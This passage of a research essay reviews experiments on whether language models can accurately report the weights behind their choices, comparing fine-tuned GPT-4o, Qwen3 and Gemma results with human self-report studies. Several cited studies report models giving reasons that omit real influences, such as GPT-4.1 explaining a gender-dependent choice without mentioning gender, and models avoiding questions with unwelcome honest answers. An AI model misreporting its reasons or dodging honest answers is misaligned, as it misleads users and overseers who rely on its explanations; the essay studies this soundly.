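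The correlation of 0.54 fits either possibility because the learned and target weights are so similar. The correlation between the reports and the *target* weights would help to distinguish the two possibilities. If GPT-4o's reports depend only on the targets, their correlation with the learned weights is their correlation with the targets multiplied by 0.84, so the correlation with the targets should be 0.54 / 0.84, or about 0.64. If the reports depend only on the learned weights, it should be 0.54 × 0.84, or about 0.45. For GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding figures are 0.57 and 0.44.

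Even a result near 0.45 would be hard to interpret. Plunkett and colleagues think the learned weights plausibly depart from the targets because of common-sense biases, such as assuming that most people would like a larger condo. A model might recall something like the target weights and adjust them towards common sense when it reports them. Its reports would then follow many of the departures without drawing on the process that picks condos. A better test would use only departures that common sense doesn't predict, or control statistically for what the original model reports.

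Estimation error biases the comparison in the other direction, making the reports look more closely tied to the targets than they are. The learned weights are estimated from fifty choices per character, so part of their apparent departure from the targets is noise that no report could track. More test choices per character would reduce the problem, and they are easy to collect.

### Leaving out the characters

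One could object that a report about Macbeth isn't a self-report. The model may have learned about Macbeth's taste in condos as a fact about a fictional person, just as it might learn from a new edition of the play that he has a scar.

Plunkett and colleagues used characters partly to keep the hundred kinds of decision distinct, and partly to avoid a conflict with the models' earlier training, which may have taught them to deny having preferences. In a later summary, they report that similar experiments without the characters, in which they told the model to make the choices as itself, had similar results, but they give no figures. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on the role-play, although a model can store a fact about itself as easily as one about a fictional character such as Macbeth.

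### Repeating the experiment on other models

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-4. They again used a hundred characters with five random weights each, but trained adapters instead of fine-tuning the whole network. Plunkett is also an author of this study, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

All five Qwen3 models tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned the choices. By the end of training, their learned weights correlated with the targets at around 0.9. Only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of being able to report those weights.

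Before any preference training, all but the smallest Qwen3 model reported their native weights better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. Preference training then replaced the native weights with random ones, and the reports stopped matching the weights. Later in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to match again, now for weights it could not have inferred from common sense.

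A run with better training settings shows the delay more clearly. At the 1,000th training step, the 32-billion-parameter model's learned weights already correlated with the targets at 0.82, but self-report accuracy was 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and self-report accuracy to 0.83. (These are per-character averages, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's pooled 0.54.) At 32 examples per step, the model had by then been trained on about 960 choices per character, compared with GPT-4o's fifty, repeated three times each.

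A typical run would probably score lower than 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 random combinations of training settings and kept the one with the highest average of decision performance and self-report accuracy. They never trained the model on reports, but they chose the settings partly for how accurately the model reported. The result is good evidence that preference training alone can lead to accurate reports, though we can't infer much from it about how often that happens.

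The Gemma-4 results give some idea of how much the settings matter. Atkinson and colleagues sampled 15 configurations across a small and a 31-billion-parameter model. Some of the 31-billion runs combined a correlation of at least 0.9 between learned and target weights with a self-report accuracy of at least 0.8. In every other run that learned the choices well, self-report accuracy was 0.3 or lower. The long delay didn't recur in Gemma-4, where self-report accuracy either rose along with the correlation or stayed low. Two copies of a model can therefore make the characters' choices about equally well even though only one can describe its weights accurately.

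GPT-4o-mini is hard to fit into this pattern because it is smaller than GPT-4o but reported its weights about as well. OpenAI did not disclose the size of either model, so GPT-4o-mini may have been large enough to do this. Size may also matter less than how a model was trained before the experiment.

Some of the smaller models did worse than guessing. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 had clearly negative self-report accuracy, so they tended to report liking the features that their choices counted against. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. If the models had failed to connect their choices with their reports, the correlation should have been near zero, so a negative one suggests that training affected the reports, but in the wrong direction.

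Mid-sized models may report their weights poorly because of where training stores the preferences. Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter version has 40 layers, and it could not report its weights accurately when the adapters covered all of them. It became markedly better when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only later layers didn't help, even with a similar number of adjustable parameters, so the improvement didn't come just from making the adapter smaller. The model thus seems to have been capable of accurate reports all along, but the usual way of training it didn't produce them.

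Wang and colleagues found something similar with a different task. They trained Gemma 3 12B on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as f(x) = 3x + 2, and then tested whether it could describe the function. It almost always failed with adapters in every layer but often succeeded with a single adapter in an early layer. They think the smaller adapter probably helps by keeping the model from fitting the training examples too narrowly. That wouldn't explain why small adapters in the late layers of Qwen3-14B also failed.

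Atkinson and colleagues also tested the 32-billion-parameter model at various points in its training, letting it reason in writing before it answered, although it had learned the choices without doing so. Self-report accuracy stayed comparatively high throughout, without the early collapse. This result comes from a single run. The test also relaxes one of the original controls, because a model that can write before it reports could try out some choices for the character and infer the weights from those.

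## Training models to report their weights more accurately

After preference training, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report the characters' weights moderately well. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the same models on examples of correct reports, and their accuracy rose considerably. It is less clear what the models learned from the examples, because some possible explanations for the improvement involve no gain in self-knowledge.

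### Fifty correct reports

In Experiment 2, Plunkett and colleagues ran a second round of fine-tuning, which they call introspection training. Each example was the report prompt for one character, followed by that character's five target weights. If Macbeth's target weights included +80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height, the model learned to give those numbers when asked how heavily it had weighted each feature in choosing between two condos as Macbeth.

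Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on only fifty examples, one for each of the first fifty characters, and tested them on the other fifty characters. The models had learned to choose for the characters in the test set, but had never seen those characters' weights written down. The researchers then swapped the two halves, repeated the procedure and averaged the results.

With OpenAI's default settings, a model went through the fifty examples three times and adjusted its parameters after each one, which makes 150 adjustments. Preference training had involved 1,500, each based on ten examples. (The learning-rate multiplier, which scales the size of each adjustment, was 2 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for GPT-4o-mini in both rounds.)

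Training raised self-report accuracy from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.68 to 0.80) and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini (0.69 to 0.81). The interval for the two models' overall gain was 0.16 to 0.29, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the models would now report a weight's direction correctly about three times in four, up from about two in three. Error-free reports could have scored at least 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so training closed at most about two-thirds of the gap between the original accuracy and that of an error-free report.

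The new examples can't have given the models the test answers, because the target weights are independent random draws. Macbeth's weights for condos carry no information about Jason Bourne's weights for vacuum cleaners. If a model reports Bourne's weights more accurately after seeing Macbeth's, it must be making better use of information that preference training had already left in the network. It may have become better at finding that information, or just better at putting it into numbers.

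### Target weights as the correct answers

Plunkett and colleagues used the target weights as the correct answers in training, although a perfectly accurate report would state the learned weights. They did this to rule out a way for the model to score better without having more information about its weights.

Suppose that Macbeth's target weight on ceiling height is −60 but the learned weight is −40, and that his target weight on floor area is +30 but the learned weight is +45. Both learned weights are closer than the targets to what most people want, which is high ceilings and plenty of space. If such departures were common, a model trained to report the learned weights could learn to shift its answers towards ordinary tastes. That would make its reports about Bourne more accurate too, even if it had learned nothing new about how it chooses for him.

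The rule might have helped a fair amount. For GPT-4o, the target weights account for about 71% of the variation in the learned weights (the square of their 0.84 correlation). Some of the remaining 29% is error in estimating the learned weights from fifty choices, but the rest could be leftover common sense.

Training on target weights does not teach a model to move its answers towards common sense, because the targets are random. They go against ordinary tastes about as often as they agree with them, so moving an answer that way makes it worse as often as better.

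The drawback is that the training answers are slightly wrong as self-reports. For example, a model that correctly reports a weight of −40 for ceiling height is trained to say −60. This may matter less than it seems. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on explanations of their earlier behaviour often explained their current behaviour better, provided that training also kept the behaviour from changing much.

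The choice of answers also doesn't rule out recall, since introspection training would reward a model for reciting a stored summary of Macbeth's training choices. The comparison suggested for Experiment 1 would be more informative here because the gap between the predicted correlations is wider than before introspection training. GPT-4o's reports should now correlate with the target weights at about 0.88 if they depend only on the targets, and at about 0.62 if they depend only on the learned weights. Plunkett and colleagues don't give this correlation, but they have published their data, so others could calculate it.

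The published figures also don't show how closely the choices followed the target weights after introspection training. If practice at stating Macbeth's weights made the models choose more consistently, part of the gain could come from a change in the choices rather than from more accurate reports. I expect this effect to be small after 150 adjustments on prompts that never ask for a choice, but the figures don't rule it out.

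### Decisions for which nobody instilled weights

Experiment 2 leaves open whether the training helps only with preferences that came from fine-tuning. If so, the training would be less useful, because the influences people most want to know about are usually ones nobody put there on purpose. Experiment 3 therefore tested the models' native weights.

Plunkett and colleagues added a hundred new characters that had not appeared in preference training, each with a new kind of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models made a hundred choices for each character and reported their weights as before. Because the new characters served as the test, introspection training used all hundred of the original characters instead of holding some back.

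Self-report accuracy on the new characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The interval for the overall gain (0.21 to 0.35) overlaps with the one in Experiment 2, so there is no good evidence that training helped more with one kind of weight than the other.

Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improves the models' ability to explain their behaviour more generally. The gain in accuracy clearly transferred to native weights, but whether self-knowledge also transferred is less clear, because models can partly guess native weights, unlike random ones, from common sense.

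A model could report its native weights fairly accurately by guessing what most people want. Suppose its weights correlate at 0.9 and its reports at 0.8 with what most people want, and the weights and reports are otherwise unrelated. The reports would then correlate with the weights at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, about the accuracy that both models reached. Nobody has measured either of the first two correlations, so this isn't an estimate of what happened. But because guessing could work this well, a correlation of 0.71 with native weights is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a correlation of 0.54 with random ones.

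Before introspection training, both models reported their native weights slightly less accurately than the random ones (0.46 against 0.54, and 0.40 against 0.50). This doesn't fit well with guessing, since common sense should have helped only with the native weights. The differences may be due to chance. Preference training may also have made common-sense guesses less likely, since the models had just been trained on five thousand choices by people with arbitrary tastes and might have treated Valjean's tastes as arbitrary too. Testing how accurately the original GPT-4o reported its native weights before any fine-tuning would help, but the paper doesn't include that test.

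### What might have improved

One explanation is that the models only learned how to use the scale. They have to report how heavily they weighted each dimension, from −100 to 100, but the prompt doesn't define negative numbers. A model that strongly prefers low prices could reasonably answer 60, meaning that it weighted price heavily, when the correct answer under the scoring is −60.

This kind of misunderstanding can greatly lower the correlation between reported and native weights. Suppose the native weights for Valjean's cereal are −60 on price, −30 on sugar, +50 on fibre, +40 on protein and +20 on box size. A report with the same numbers but no minus signs has an r of −0.27. Restoring the two minus signs raises r to 1. About half of the 250 numbers in fifty correct reports are negative, which is plenty to make the sign convention clear.

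The models can't have ignored all minus signs in Experiment 1, because unsigned reports have a correlation of about zero with weights that are random and as often negative as positive. But a model that knew every target weight exactly and left out the minus signs for half of the characters would have a pooled r of about 0.55 with those weights. An accuracy of 0.54 could therefore come from leaving out minus signs as well as from poor knowledge of the weights. A simple check would be to count how often the reports had the wrong sign before and after introspection training.

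The size of the reported weights could also matter, because the pooled correlation is lower if a model uses large numbers for condos and small ones for loans. The training examples all draw on the same range, which might lead the model to use it more evenly across decisions. They might also make the model's ten reports for each character more consistent, which would reduce the noise in their average.

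However, the largest Qwen3 model that Atkinson and colleagues trained learned to use the scale without seeing any correct reports, so a lack of examples wasn't why its early reports were inaccurate. Differences in how it used the range for each character can't explain its later improvement either, because Atkinson and colleagues scored each character separately. GPT-4o may be different, but it had seen only fifty choices per character, and more preference training at that stage might have improved its reports about as much as introspection training did.

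Better guesses about typical preferences don't explain the results of Experiment 2 well, because such guesses are almost useless there. They also don't easily explain the gain in Experiment 3, where the training answers were random and so contained no information about what people usually want. If anything, those answers should have taught the models to expect unusual preferences.

However, common sense and a better grasp of the scale could together account for all of the gain in Experiment 3, without any change in the model's self-knowledge. Before the training, a model might already have made sensible guesses about what Valjean would want from a cereal but expressed them badly. Once it had learned that a dislike takes a minus sign, the same guesses would produce a much more accurate report. I don't see anything in the published results that rules this out.

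It remains a serious possibility that the model in Experiment 2 was recalling stored facts. Preference training might have created something like a description of Bourne as a man who wants suction and hates noise, and introspection training might have taught the model to look it up. This would be an example of the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett describe.

Experiment 3 is evidence that this explanation doesn't account for both gains. The models never saw Valjean choose a cereal during fine-tuning, so preference training can't have taught them a description of his taste in cereals that they could later recall. They might know other relevant facts, such as what a poor man in nineteenth-century France would look for in food, but then the explanation would again be common sense. It is quite possible that the gain in Experiment 2 came from better recall and the gain in Experiment 3 from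 better use of the scale.

Better access to the decision process would explain both gains. If the training taught the models to consult whatever makes them choose one option over another, it should improve their reports for both Bourne and Valjean by roughly similar amounts, as it did. But we should also see similar gains if the training taught the models to use the scale better.

A further result from Atkinson and colleagues makes a general change in the network more plausible. They took copies of their Qwen3 model from step 1,000, when it reported its weights badly, and from step 3,000, when it reported them well. They then added one new character to each copy, training both on the same choices. In the 32 pairs they analysed, both copies chose well for the new character, but the later copy always reported the new weights with an accuracy above 0.9, while the earlier copy always scored below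 0.3. They selected the pairs for this contrast, so we can't tell how common it is. But since both copies learned from the same data, the difference must come from the model as it was before the character was added. Some networks seem able to report new preferences more readily than others, and introspection training might make GPT-4o more like the networks that do so readily.

Even if a trained model reports its weights accurately, the ability may be new. Singh and colleagues argue that fine-tuning experiments show the kinds of self-report that training can induce, because training may install a task-specific mechanism instead of revealing a general capacity. This distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants accurate reports, but it matters for predicting where the reports will stay accurate. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices between options with five numerical features.

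### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct control would be to give the same introspection training to the original GPT-4o, which has had no preference training. The hundred "correct" reports would be false for this model, since it doesn't weigh condos in the way they describe, but they would still show it how to use the scale. If its accuracy on native weights rose by about as much as in Experiment 3, better access to its own decisions would not be needed to explain the gain. If its accuracy didn't change, that would suggest the gain in Experiment 3 depended on the reports being true, and recall and access would become the main candidate explanations.

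The original models that Plunkett and colleagues tested in Experiment 1 can't serve as this control, because they had no introspection training.

A related control shuffles the answers between characters, so that the model learns, for example, to give Bourne's five numbers for Macbeth. This keeps the format, the range and the mix of positive and negative numbers, but breaks the connection with the model's choices. It can be tested on random weights as well as native ones. A gain from shuffled answers would be good evidence for the scale explanation, but a loss would be harder to interpret, because false answers might train the model to produce arbitrary numbers instead of using the information it has about its weights.

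It would be even easier to skip the training and add a sentence to the prompt explaining that a negative number means less is better. If this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.54 to near 0.74, it would mean that the model had learned mostly how to use the scale from introspection training.

Neither test would show that a model uses information about its own weights that other models lack. Researchers can test this by training a second model to report the first one's weights and checking whether it is as accurate as the first. Binder and colleagues used this approach for models that predict their own answers.

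This control is harder to interpret with instilled weights. If the second model is also trained on Macbeth's choices to inform it about his weights, it would acquire those weights and could introspect on its own copy of them. If it then matched the first model, either both or neither could be introspecting. Native weights suit the test better because the two models may have different ones. One could train GPT-4o-mini on reports of GPT-4o's native weights for some characters and compare it with GPT-4o on the rest.

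The existing data allow a rough version of this test. In Experiment 3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both made choices and reported weights for the same hundred new characters. If GPT-4o's reports match its own native weights no better than they match GPT-4o-mini's, the reports probably contain little beyond common sense that both models share. A closer match with its own weights would be more encouraging but not conclusive, because GPT-4o might have its own version of common sense.

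Plunkett and colleagues ran none of the three main controls: the untrained model, the shuffled answers or the second model. Atkinson and colleagues didn't run them in their follow-up either, because they used no introspection training.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar control on a different task when they re-examined a set of label-prediction experiments. In one experiment, they randomised the labels used to define the relevant pattern of internal activity, so that the pattern no longer corresponded to a meaningful property of the text. The models then did little better than always guessing the most common answer. This shows how much such a control can change the interpretation of a result, though it doesn't tell us what would happen with shuffled attribute weights.

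In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained a single adapter to make a model describe behaviour it has learned. They trained it on many versions of one model, each with a different implanted behaviour, such as playing down medical problems. Because the right description differs between versions, the adapter can't succeed by always giving the same answer. However, they leave it to future work to test whether the method produces introspection in the strict sense of privileged access.

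The most discouraging results have come from controls that test whether a second model can predict the first model's behaviour just as well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automated way to find what causes a model's unexpected behaviour by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. In a follow-up post on training models to predict and explain their behaviour, the same team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to predict whether a given edit would change its own behaviour. They then trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when they swapped the models' roles.

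The team favors the explanation that training gives a model a good general idea of how the target model tends to behave, which any capable model could learn from the same examples. Something similar could have happened in Experiment 3, although predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from reporting attribute weights. The evidence from this kind of control is also mixed. According to the post, Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction when models predicted whether a hint in the prompt would affect an answer, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found one using the same pair of models as the post. The team doesn't know why the results differ.

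## Self-report in people and in models without special training

Early psychological studies mostly suggested that people know little about their own decision weights. Cash and Oppenheimer describe studies that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which participants couldn't say accurately what had influenced their opinion of a film or their choice of socks. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices. On this view, a person who explains a choice is usually working out a plausible reason after the fact, much as an onlooker would.

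Other researchers of the period, whose work Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, had participants make a long series of judgements and then state how heavily they had weighted each piece of information. The researchers compared these statements with weights from a linear regression, which is essentially the design of the condo experiment. Cash and Oppenheimer point out that participants often had to make more than a hundred judgements, which may have tired them and pushed them towards simpler rules than they would normally use. Morris and colleagues object that the researchers assumed everyone computes a weighted sum, and so probably misjudged people who used a shortcut and described it correctly.

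### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said separately which direction they preferred. In the film study, they had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, so their choices had a small consequence.

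In two further studies, each observer saw all of one earlier participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights. Morris and colleagues paid the observers, but not the original choosers, for accuracy. The table shows the average correlation between the reported weights and the weights estimated from the choices.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
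|---|---|---|---|
| All choosers | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Choosers who used more than one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

The second row is included because a person who uses a single attribute has an easy report to make. The estimated weights are 1 for that attribute and 0 for the other eight, so naming the right one gives an r of 1, and naming a wrong one gives about −0.13. Around half of the participants in the home studies chose this way, but leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. When Morris and colleagues counted only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, so people didn't score well merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored.

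These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

People knew less about how they used the weights. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which combination of three common shortcuts they had used, if any, though this was better than the one in six expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective people consider themselves didn't predict it.

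Observers scored 0.63 for homes using the choices and some common sense, so the choosers' correlation of 0.80 is less impressive than it looks. The choosers' 0.17 advantage over observers is better evidence that they know something extra. In the film study the choosers were less accurate, but their advantage was larger, at 0.25. Their reports explained about five times as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports did, compared with twice as much for homes.

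The extra knowledge need not come from introspection. Choosers might remember choosing a home in the past, or have a theory about themselves, such as that they would hate living somewhere small. As evidence against this explanation, Morris and colleagues found that choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films weren't more accurate, and neither were observers demographically similar to the person they were judging. They don't consider the explanation ruled out, and they suggest changing how people choose in a way those people couldn't predict, then checking whether their reports change too. Plunkett and colleagues came close to this test when they fine-tuned models to choose according to random target weights. The fine-tuning changed the models' choices in ways the models could not have predicted, and their reports partly reflected the change.

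Morris and colleagues see their results as evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's broad claim, but the two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Participants had all nine attributes in a table in front of them and knew to base their choices on these. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of less explicit influences, and less willing to admit to some of them, such as social biases. A person could know quite well how they weighed size against traffic and still miss an influence that wasn't in the table.

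### The Knowledge of Weights task

Cash and Oppenheimer explain why this kind of knowledge matters with the example of a car buyer who tells the salesman that off-road ability is the top priority but cares more about fuel economy. The buyer goes home with a Jeep and is unhappy about spending $100 a week on petrol.

Their Knowledge of Weights task is much shorter than Morris and colleagues' task. After only 14 choices among homes with six attributes, participants report their weights in two formats. In one, they rate the importance of each attribute from 1 to 9. In the other, they divide 100% among the six attributes, so they can raise one only by lowering another. The percentages force people to make trade-offs, whereas a participant can rate everything 9, which says nothing about relative importance. The instructions ask people to think back to the choices they made and not to judge how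 important each attribute seems now. Otherwise, somebody could answer from their general values without knowing anything about their choices. (They may do so anyway, since nothing in the answer would give it away.)

Cash and Oppenheimer found a correlation of 0.54, well below the 0.80 and 0.86 in Morris and colleagues' home studies. The lower figure may not mean that people knew their weights less well. The shorter task estimated weights from fourteen choices instead of a hundred, which makes the estimates noisier. Its importance scores also have no sign, so participants got no credit for knowing that they like space and dislike traffic, which is probably the easiest part of the report to get right.

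*Worth the Weight* applies the same task to language models and compares them with 436 people. In its first study, ChatGPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. In its second, three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were at least as accurate as people. None of these models had had anything like introspection training for the task. The authors conclude that models can know their decision weights as well as people do, but that this ability is relatively new.

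The result for ChatGPT-4o fits with Experiment 3 of Plunkett and colleagues, in which GPT-4o reported its native weights with only moderate accuracy before introspection training. The meaning of the newer models' improvement depends on whether they could see their earlier choices when they reported their weights. A model with its 14 choices still in the context window can analyse them, as Morris and colleagues' observers did, and newer models are better at analysis. Comparing such reports with people's would be reasonable, since people can also remember some of their choices, but the reports wouldn't be evidence of introspection. A model that reports in a fresh window can't analyse its choices, though it could still do well by guessing what most buyers want from a home.

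The newer models might also choose more consistently. People's inconsistency lowers their scores by adding noise to the estimated weights, so a model that makes the same trade-offs every time would score higher than a person even if its reports were no better.

### Models that explain a choice they have just made

Models do less well on some other tasks. Freedman and Toni tested eight versions of four models, including GPT-5-mini. In 61% of cases, the attribute that a model named as decisive for its choice matched the one that the regression identified. At most three of the four attributes could favour the chosen option, so a model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would have been right at least about a third of the time.

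The 61% figure understates the models' accuracy. Freedman and Toni count an answer as right if it names the attribute that most favours the option the regression predicts, but the regression mispredicts the model's choice about 20% of the time. In those cases, the attribute counted as right favours the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to give it as its reason. The practical maximum is therefore about 80%, and the models' answers were right in roughly three-quarters of the cases where a match was realistic.

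Freedman and Toni also had each model, in a fresh context, rate how decisive each attribute was without asking it to choose. The top-rated attribute also matched the regression's top attribute 61% of the time. If models had special insight into a choice while making it, one would expect the answers they gave along with the choice to be more accurate. Both sets of answers seem instead to come from the same general sense of what matters in a drug or a piece of software.

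A larger experiment shows which influences models leave out when they explain their choices. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models recommend one of five invented hotels and give a reason in a sentence or two. They randomized the hotels' features and their order in the list, so any effect on the recommendations is causal. A top guest rating raised the chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points compared with the lowest rating, and a high price lowered it by 30.0 points. An environmental certificate raised it by 11.6 points and a large number of reviews by 8.3, while belonging to a chain lowered it by 1.8.

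The reasons the models gave roughly followed these effects. For each model, Baig and colleagues compared the ranking of attributes in its stated reasons with their ranking by actual influence, and found rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But the models hardly ever mentioned the number of reviews, and they mentioned the brand more often than its small effect justified. They also left out the hotel's place in the list, although first place was worth about $12 a night on average and roughly ten times that for one model.

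Some of these errors probably reflect what people consider a good reason. People don't usually recommend a hotel because it came first in a list, so a model that imitates human recommendations won't give that reason, regardless of its self-knowledge. Travellers often mention brand, so the same model would overstate its importance. A model that wrote plausible reasons without any self-knowledge would make both mistakes and still get the importance of rating and price right. The correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 are therefore compatible with very little self-knowledge.

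### Reporting the costs of a wrong diagnosis

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested weights on outcomes instead of visible features. The models decided whether a patient had an illness and could also defer the decision. Such a decision depends on how likely the illness is and how bad each mistake would be. The researchers asked the models for the probability separately, then used the decisions to estimate the relative weights the models gave to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

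Suppose a patient has a 15% chance of being ill, and a false alarm is a loss of 1. If missing an illness is a loss of 10, calling the patient healthy has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, and calling them ill has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the model should call them ill. If a miss is a loss of only 3, calling the patient healthy has an expected loss of 0.45 and becomes the better choice. A model that reports weighting misses 10 times as heavily as false alarms, but decides as if the ratio were 3, will therefore call this patient healthy when its report implies it would call them ill.

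The models' reports had errors of this kind. They often exaggerated how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues checked how many of each model's decisions followed from its stated costs, and how many followed from the costs they had estimated:

| Model | Decisions that fit the stated costs | Decisions that fit the estimated costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
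| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

The estimated costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the decisions. But the researchers had only two cost ratios to adjust, so overfitting can't explain a gap as large as GPT-5's at minimal reasoning. Much of that gap may come from one wrong number, the reported cost of deferring. The models deferred almost every time in some tasks, which implies that this cost was close to zero, and both versions of GPT-5 tended to overstate it. A report that sets the cost of deferring too high will get nearly all of those cases wrong, even if its other costs are right.

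It's also unclear which decisions the reports should match. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the models became more decisive and the estimated costs changed considerably. GPT-5 at high reasoning then made every decision in line with its new estimated costs. If a model weighs the outcomes differently under each prompt, the same report can hardly be accurate for both. Random weights from fine-tuning are more convenient here because the experimenters train and test the model with the same prompt.

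### Stated principles and actual choices

Several studies ask models about general principles and then check whether the models' choices follow those principles. In *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then made choices in specific situations. On average, the share of answers that favoured a given principle differed between the general and specific versions of a question by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

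Not all of these differences are failures of self-knowledge. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. A model can answer this correctly about people in general and still choose differently when it plays one particular person. In another case, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then refused to swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but the model had never agreed to sacrifice two people.

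The explanation GPT-4.1 gave for one of its choices is better evidence. Playing Peter, it preferred a very attractive partner to a higher-earning one of average looks. When only the names and genders were changed, so that it was playing Kate, it preferred the higher earner. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and financial stability, which would have applied equally to Peter, and didn't mention gender.

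*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such results depend on the answers a model can give. The study had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to choose every time, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. When they could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

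The likely reason is that forcing a model to choose between two values it hardly distinguishes, perhaps creativity and adaptability, adds noise to its stated ranking. Leaving those answers out keeps only the stronger preferences. But when the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below because few decisive choices were left. The same model's stated priorities can therefore seem to match its choices well or not at all, depending on the answer format. The condo reports avoid part of this problem because a model can give a feature a weight of 0 to show indifference.

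Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of its priorities into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and did so consistently for the Claude models.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that choices like those in Gu and colleagues' study are still hypothetical because they have no consequences. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the one it picked. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and most chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They measured choices, not self-reports, but these preferences would make a good test of self-report because a model that only described how it is supposed to behave would probably deny avoiding uncomfortable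 questions.

### Do trained models know their weights as well as people do?

After introspection training, the weights that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported correlated with their learned weights at an r of about 0.75. This r pools the weights from many kinds of decision, so it isn't the same measure as the 0.57 and 0.86 that Morris and colleagues found for people, which are averages of one r per person.

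Morris and colleagues also ran one regression across all participants to predict reported weights from estimated ones, which gives a figure closer to a pooled correlation. The standardised slopes, which would equal the correlation in a simple regression, were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. Excluding people who used a single attribute lowered them to 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43. By comparison, the trained models look at least as good as people, and even their accuracy before introspection training (0.54 and 0.50) looks fairly ordinary for a person.

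The regression is also a fairer comparison because it gives each attribute its own average, so people get little credit for knowing what everyone knows, such as that traffic is unpleasant. Common knowledge couldn't help the models either, because their target weights were random. The comparison still isn't exact, since the regression also adjusts for differences between people.

The best available model figure on a measure similar to the one used for the human averages is 0.83, which Atkinson and colleagues found for their 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without training it on correct reports. This is about as high as the results for homes, but it comes from the best of 15 training configurations, whereas the human averages include people who did badly.

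The comparison is much less favourable to models when it concerns ordinary preferences. People want different things from a home, and in Morris and colleagues' study, choosers knew more about their own wants than observers could infer. Models seem to differ less from one another. In Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' study, two models' rankings of question types typically correlated at about 0.79, so a model could describe its own preferences fairly accurately by describing a typical model's. If the same is true of homes, the newer models in *Worth the Weight* could match people's accuracy with much less self-knowledge.

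The two groups also faced different difficulties. Morris and colleagues' participants had just made their choices and could remember some of them, while the fine-tuned models reported in a fresh context window. But only the models had been given examples of correct reports, either fifty or a hundred. The models also had to express direction with a minus sign that the prompt didn't explain, while people answered separate questions about direction. Those questions confused participants in the first home study, so Morris and colleagues reworded them for the later ones. Average accuracy for homes then rose from 0.80 to 0.86, although the set of choices had also changed.

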